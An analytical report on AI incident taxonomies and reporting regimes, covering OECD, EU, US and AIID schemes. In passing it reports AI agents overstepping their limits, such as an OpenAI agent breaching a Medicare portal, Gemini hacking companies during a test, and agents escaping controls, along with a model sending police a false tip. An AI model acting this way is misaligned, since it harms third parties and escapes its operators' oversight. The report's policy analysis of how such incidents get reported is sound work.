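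The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative runs contests in which programs match the same ontologies and organisers compare the results with reference mappings. According to Tordai and colleagues, programs in its 2009 library contest largely failed on very large or multilingual vocabularies. Those programs came long before today's language models, so their failure is weak evidence about what is possible now.

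Older methods of matching terms relied heavily on similar wording. When Tordai and colleagues compared biomedical terms by name, 99% of matches between two preferred names were correct, but only 36% of matches between two synonyms were. Language models can also use definitions, which should help with pairs such as "hallucination" and "confabulation" that share no words. But using these models could make mistakes harder to spot, because they can write convincing reasons for bad matches.

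Neither the IBM papers nor the Eticas paper reports precision or recall for its mappings. A fair test would start with two AI taxonomies that experts had matched by hand, first working separately and then resolving their disagreements. The test should also include categories that have no counterpart, because a matching program needs to be able to return "none of these". Rao and colleagues' model forced technical failures into a category that didn't fit.

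The scoring should report results separately for each relation, because a program can match the right pair of categories but label a broad match as exact. Finding the pair is the easier part, and the wrong label would still cause errors when mappings are chained.

### Linking records without matching categories

Organisations can avoid much of the work of translating between taxonomies if they only need to know when two records describe the same event. CVE numbers already let them match records of the same software flaw, even when a software maker's repair notice and a government warning describe it in different words and give it different severity ratings.

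AI incident databases could link their records by storing each other's incident numbers. Where no shared number exists, software can look for records that cite the same news article, then compare dates, companies and places. A person should check the uncertain cases, since one article may describe several incidents.

Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that nearly all AIID records have a title, description, date and alleged deployer. Taxonomy labels are much less complete. A mapping can't translate a missing label, but software can often still link the record using the other fields.

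Linking matters within AIID's own collection, which had about four processed reports for every incident in March 2026 (5,499 for 1,366), according to MIT tracker figures that Krawczyk and colleagues cite.

Linking two databases removes duplicates and brings together details that only one of them has. It can also provide a rough estimate of how many incidents are in neither. Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 50 appear in both. Together they contain 300 different incidents. The second database contains a quarter of the first one's incidents (50 of 200). If it contained the same share of all incidents, there would be about 600 in total (150 ÷ 0.25), half of them in neither database.

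This estimate assumes that appearing in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. But both rely on the news, so they tend to find the same well-publicised cases. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also assumes that the two databases use the same definition of an incident, which linking can't ensure.

Incident numbers alone wouldn't have shown that the three pharmacy chains had the same faulty chatbot, because three separate events would correctly have three different numbers. A shared product identifier would have connected them, even with three different category labels, as long as each record named the software's supplier.

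An identifier for the fault itself would be even more useful. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) gives separate numbers to weaknesses in AI systems and to reports about them, so several reports can point to one weakness. Krawczyk and colleagues could see only 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports in it. Before the pharmacy cases could share a vulnerability number, someone would have to establish that they had the same fault, which is much harder than noticing that they involved the same product.

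Researchers still can't use linked records to count how many incidents in both databases involved over-reliance on AI, because that requires a common category, but linked records can help them build one. If 100 incidents labelled "false medical information" in one database also appear in another, and their labels there divide 60/40 between "wrong dose" and "wrong diagnosis", the relation between the categories is fairly clear. The mapping would then be based on how coders use the labels as well as on the written definitions.

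Librarians can match subjects from different lists by looking at books catalogued under more than one list. Tordai and colleagues tested high-confidence matches that other researchers had derived this way and found that between 54% and 95% were correct, depending on which two lists were compared. The same method could use incidents classified under more than one taxonomy. AI databases have far fewer incidents than libraries have books, so it would work best for common categories, and people would still have to match the rare ones by reading the definitions.

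## Who could set and maintain a shared scheme for AI?

Somebody has to keep a mapping or a shared set of incident numbers up to date for as long as people use it. The OECD has published a common set of reporting fields for AI incidents, but it can't make anyone use them. The EU can require companies to report, and the US government has begun to design its own reporting process. AIID hosts categories that outside organisations create and maintain.

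### How the OECD cut 88 criteria to 29

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started from four existing schemes: AIID's taxonomies, the OECD's own monitor (AIM), its framework for classifying AI systems and its portal for product recalls. Together these contained 88 criteria, or pieces of information that a report could include. The team chose 29 of them in two steps:

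1. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four schemes, such as the country, the industry and the people affected.
2. They added 19 that supplied details the first ten lacked, such as the system's task, who was reporting and the amount of harm.

Three of the four schemes belonged to the OECD, so a criterion could pass the first step without appearing in AIID at all.

Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, the system's name and the companies involved are optional. A report on the pharmacy chatbot could therefore meet the OECD's minimum without naming the chatbot or the pharmacy chain, and nobody could then link it to the cases at the other chains.

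Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory list short so that anyone could easily file a report. A customer may well not know which version of a chatbot gave the advice. But a form could require an answer and accept "unknown", as the Agent Incident Registry does. This would at least prompt people to enter a date when they have one.

Some of the permitted answers are also too broad. Reporters choose how the AI system relates to the incident from a list that includes "direct cause", "contributing factor", "human error" and "overreliance and intentional misuse". The last option covers both a patient who trusts a chatbot too much and a fraudster who uses one to cheat people. Reporters have to explain their choice in words, but an analyst who counted only the labels could not tell the two cases apart.

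The OECD published the framework as a proposal in March 2025. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test it but don't name any that have adopted it. The OECD also planned to tag AIM's entries with the new criteria and let the public submit incidents. Its article about the framework, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, describes public submissions as a future step. So far the clearest sign of influence is in the EU, where the European Commission wants its reporting rules to align with the framework.

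### How the EU's and CSET's fields compare

The European Commission has published two templates for reporting serious AI incidents. Its draft for high-risk AI systems has five sections, including administrative information and data about the system, according to the law firm OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. The other, from November 2025, is for the most powerful general-purpose models. Its fields follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

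CSET's proposal, made by Dixon and Frase in 2025, is much less detailed. Sidhu and colleagues summarise it as a set of standard components for mandatory reports. The table compares these components with the OECD's fields and the information the EU's code required when it was published in July 2025.

| Subject | OECD framework | EU code for general-purpose models | CSET's components |
|---|---|---|---|
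| Timeline | Date of first known occurrence (optional) | Start and end dates, and the chain of events | Part of the surrounding context |
| System | Name, version, companies, task and level of autonomy (all optional) | The model involved | Technical data |
| Cause | How the AI system relates to the incident (mandatory); links to the training data or model (optional) | A root cause analysis, including any failed safeguards | Technical data and surrounding context |
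| Harm | Type and severity (mandatory); amount and people affected (optional) | The harm and who suffered it | Its nature and severity, and who suffered it |
| Near misses | Yes, as hazards | Not reportable on their own | Yes |

They differ most in what they require about the cause. A developer can examine a model's inputs, outputs and safeguards, so the EU can reasonably expect a root cause analysis, whereas a pharmacy customer could only guess at the cause. A single form for both would either demand too much of the customer or let the developer leave out too much.

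The OECD's reporting format also has a weakness in that it records only one date. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. An OECD report would have a field for the July date but not for the dates of detection and disclosure, so researchers couldn't use it to compare how quickly companies notice and disclose their failures. A common form should have separate fields for when an incident happened, when someone detected it and when the authorities heard about it.

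### Which EU duties apply now

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission expected a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to apply from August 2026. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The reporting duty covers only systems that those rules class as high-risk, so it should have little practical effect until they apply.

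Once the AI Act's reporting rules apply, companies will have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues. They will also need to work out which regulator to tell. Banks already report major computer failures under a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The law firm A&O Shearman says a financial company will have to file an additional report under the AI Act only if the incident involves fundamental rights, as a discriminatory loan decision would. A search of AI Act reports alone would therefore miss most AI failures in banking.

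A filed report may not be useful. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face breach insufficient. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

### The United States has state laws and a federal plan

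No US federal law clearly requires companies to report incidents in which AI agents escape their controls, according to Fischer and Presta. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, using essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident. Fischer and Presta add that no escape so far has clearly met that definition.

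The White House has tried to fill the gap with a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. Its leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". This reporting mandate, which followed Anthropic's visa applications, is weaker than it sounds because the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Companies have strong reasons to cooperate with the White House, but a future president could drop the policy without changing any law.

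A more permanent process may follow. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system through which AI companies can warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force has 120 days from 15 October, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. In November it also considered how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

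Three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance the day after that first meeting. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

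Anthropic's visa applications fit this definition well, as Hoefer notes, and so does the breach of Hugging Face. But if an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. The White House wants reports of jailbreaks, so the two federal efforts already cover different events. The pharmacy chatbot wouldn't count as a control incident either, because it gave bad advice without breaking out of any controls.

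The agencies also tell companies to set their own severity scores for incidents, and list common scores as future work. Until common scores exist, one company could report an escape as minor while another reports the same kind of escape as severe.

NIST had earlier considered a broader classification. Slides for its work on AI incident response proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from their misuse or malfunction. The pharmacy chatbot would belong in the second. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises the resulting report, which lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among the areas that still need work.

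Formal standards could eventually supply the common definitions. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that disclosures will be unreliable without standards for reporting and analysing AI incidents. They slightly overstate the gap in saying that no such standards exist, because the European body ETSI has one for attacks on AI systems. NIST's slides also list ISO/IEC 25870, from the international standards bodies, as a resource. The OECD framework would be a natural starting point for a wider standard. People from the European Commission, NIST, AIID's parent organisation and CEN-CENELEC, which writes European standards, contributed to it.

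### One taxonomy, a common core or several side by side

The best argument for one mandatory taxonomy is that regulators can't compare companies that measure different things. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic has measured how often conversations with Claude could "disempower" users. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that these measures overlap but aren't the same, so nobody can combine the figures. It also notes that banks had to agree on categories of loss, and report them consistently, before anyone could monitor whether losses were abnormally high.

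Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align their reports before they build separate systems, because aligning them afterwards would be expensive. The United States' switch to a new list of causes of death was slow and expensive, which supports their argument.

A mandatory taxonomy would make mistakes harder to correct. If one had taken effect in 2023, it would probably have had no category for agents that escape their test environments, and every country might have needed to agree before anyone could add one. Companies would also have a reason to choose whichever label carried the fewest legal consequences. No existing body could impose a single taxonomy on both the EU and the United States.

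The OECD prefers a small common core. Every country would collect the same seven of 29 items, and could make others mandatory or add its own questions. This is politically much easier, and WHO's experience with its minimal model suggests that countries can agree on broad categories. But researchers can rely on a common core only for questions that its mandatory fields can answer. With the OECD's seven, they could compare types of harm, but not which products caused the harm or whether it was increasing.

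AIID hosts several taxonomies side by side, but it doesn't accept every one. Under the AI Incident Database's policy from May 2025, a new taxonomy has to meet several tests:

- It must be relevant to the incidents in the database and not largely duplicate an existing taxonomy.
- Experts should have developed it from research or substantial industry experience, preferably with peer review.
- Its definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes about how to classify an incident.
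- It should describe incidents without blaming anyone, and it shouldn't promote a company's products.
- Ideally, someone should be able to map it to the other main taxonomies.

This approach lets a group add categories for AI agents quickly, with only AIID's permission and without disturbing older labels. It also suits questions on which experts reasonably disagree. But coverage is patchy, because each taxonomy depends on an organisation that may lose interest or funding. CSET stopped labelling incidents in 2024. AIID now prefers taxonomies that someone has already applied to all the relevant incidents. This should improve coverage, but it may also exclude small research groups that lack the resources to do that.

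A combination of the three looks better than any one alone. The facts that identify an incident, such as its dates, the system and the supplier, should be mandatory everywhere, because people seldom have good reason to disagree about them. Causes and types of harm need more than one taxonomy. Each country can then apply its own legal threshold to the shared facts.

### Shared rules for alerting other countries

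Governments could also agree on when to warn each other without adopting the same taxonomy. Gomez and colleagues reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria, which an official would work through in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing law exclude this kind of incident, such as military use?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the official alerts other countries at once, even if nobody has been hurt.
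4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least "severe", the fourth of five levels?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Each incident goes into one of three groups. "Escalate" means it needs an international response, "alert" means other countries should know about it, and "discard" means neither is necessary. The team tried the criteria on ten incidents and escalated five, put two in the alert group and discarded three.

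Users of the chatbot Grok created non-consensual sexualised images at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score only two or three for severity, so an official who assessed them one by one would never escalate any. The fourth question led the team to treat the images as a cluster and escalate the case.

However, their account of this case isn't consistent. They say the cluster passed the severity test, but also that it didn't reach the fourth level for any single type of harm on the scale they used. Their case on psychological harm from chatbots has the same problem. They seem to have relied on their own judgement that the harm was severe. That judgement may well be right, but officials in another country could follow the same written rules and discard both cases.

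Gomez and colleagues tested only ten incidents, which they selected themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different conclusions. A better test would give officials from several countries the same 50 case files and measure how often they agreed. It should include plenty of trivial incidents, because a system that sends too many warnings will soon be ignored.

The criteria also don't suit continuous harms. If chatbots worsen some users' mental health every week in every country, the conditions for an international warning are always met. The paper proposes monitoring the rate of such harms instead, and warning other countries when it rises above an agreed level. That would require companies to use the same definitions and share figures regularly, so governments would still need a common taxonomy.

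### Why companies may still not report

A company may prefer not to fill in even a perfect reporting form, because a candid report could help someone suing the company. Hoefer notes that regulators and prosecutors could use the report too.

Governments have offered some reassurance. Under the European Commission's template for general-purpose models, reporting an incident doesn't amount to admitting wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The White House task force has recommended that federal agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity problems in good faith (Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026)). Neither measure would stop an injured customer from suing. The American one is only a recommendation, and it may not cover a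 chatbot's medical advice.

GovAI recommends piloting "safe harbour" arrangements, under which companies that report early and candidly would get some legal protection. Broad protection could let a careless company avoid responsibility by reporting quickly. Protecting the report but not the underlying facts would be safer, because a victim could still prove the case from other evidence.

Separate channels might also help with confidentiality. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a workshop presentation, distinguishes formal reports to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. A company could give the authority the basic facts and share technical details more privately. The two records would need the same incident number so that they could later be combined into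 a full account.

Embarrassment can delay a report even when the legal risk is small. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

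Companies that report honestly can also look worse than those that stay silent. If one developer reports 30 near misses and another reports none, a newspaper may well conclude that the first is more dangerous. Gomez and colleagues argue for compulsory reporting because developers are usually the only ones who can see a problem before it causes harm, and they have the least incentive to report it. A legal duty would at least put competitors in the same position, but it has to be well designed. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

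A shared scheme is also harder to set up because regulators have different jobs, and each needs some information that the others don't. California's emergency office wants to know about catastrophic risks, while the state's attorney general can sue over the same incident. A bank regulator cares whether customers can access their money. Companies may tell one regulator less if they expect it to pass everything to another. The White House task force has called for clearer and less duplicative reporting requirements. A shared core of facts would reduce the duplication, but lawmakers would still have to decide which agencies may see the rest and what they may use it for.

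### Who would pay, and who would settle disputes?

Checking the labels in a shared database needn't be very expensive. AIM adds 10 to 30 entries a day. At 20 minutes each, checking their labels would take about 1,200 to 3,650 hours a year, or roughly one to two full-time jobs. Updating the definitions, mappings and software would need more people, as would investigating incidents.

Each source of funding has risks. Governments could pay through the OECD or a national agency, but public budgets can be cut quickly, as happened to AHRQ, which runs the American patient safety database. Charities and volunteers have kept AIID going, though it depends heavily on one editor. AI companies could pay fees based on their turnover, as drug companies do for MedDRA. That seems the most reliable option for a scheme that companies have to use, provided the fees are compulsory and paying them doesn't give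 companies votes on the categories. Matias and Zhang recommend strong rules for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest.

Companies could also run a scheme themselves. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting misalignment. Developers have the money and the technical records, and they can change a category within days, but they would also decide whether their own failures count under the scheme.

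Legal disputes belong with regulators and courts. If OpenAI and the AI Office disagree about whether a breach was a serious incident, a database editor can't settle the question. The editor can record the facts and the official decision without changing the database's own labels.

Disputes over descriptive labels need a different procedure. AIID wants definitions clear enough to resolve these disputes, but its taxonomy policy doesn't specify who decides them. Under the policy, organisations with a continuing commitment to classify incidents may be invited to take part in AIID's decisions. This rewards the organisations that do the classifying, but they could end up ruling on complaints about their own taxonomies.

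A small panel from several organisations, like the ICAO group that checks how countries classify aviation accidents, would be more independent. It could review a random sample of records as well as the ones people complain about, since companies will rarely complain about a label that is too lenient. When the panel can't agree, it should publish both labels with the reasons for each. A company could attach its objection to the record but shouldn't be able to change the label.
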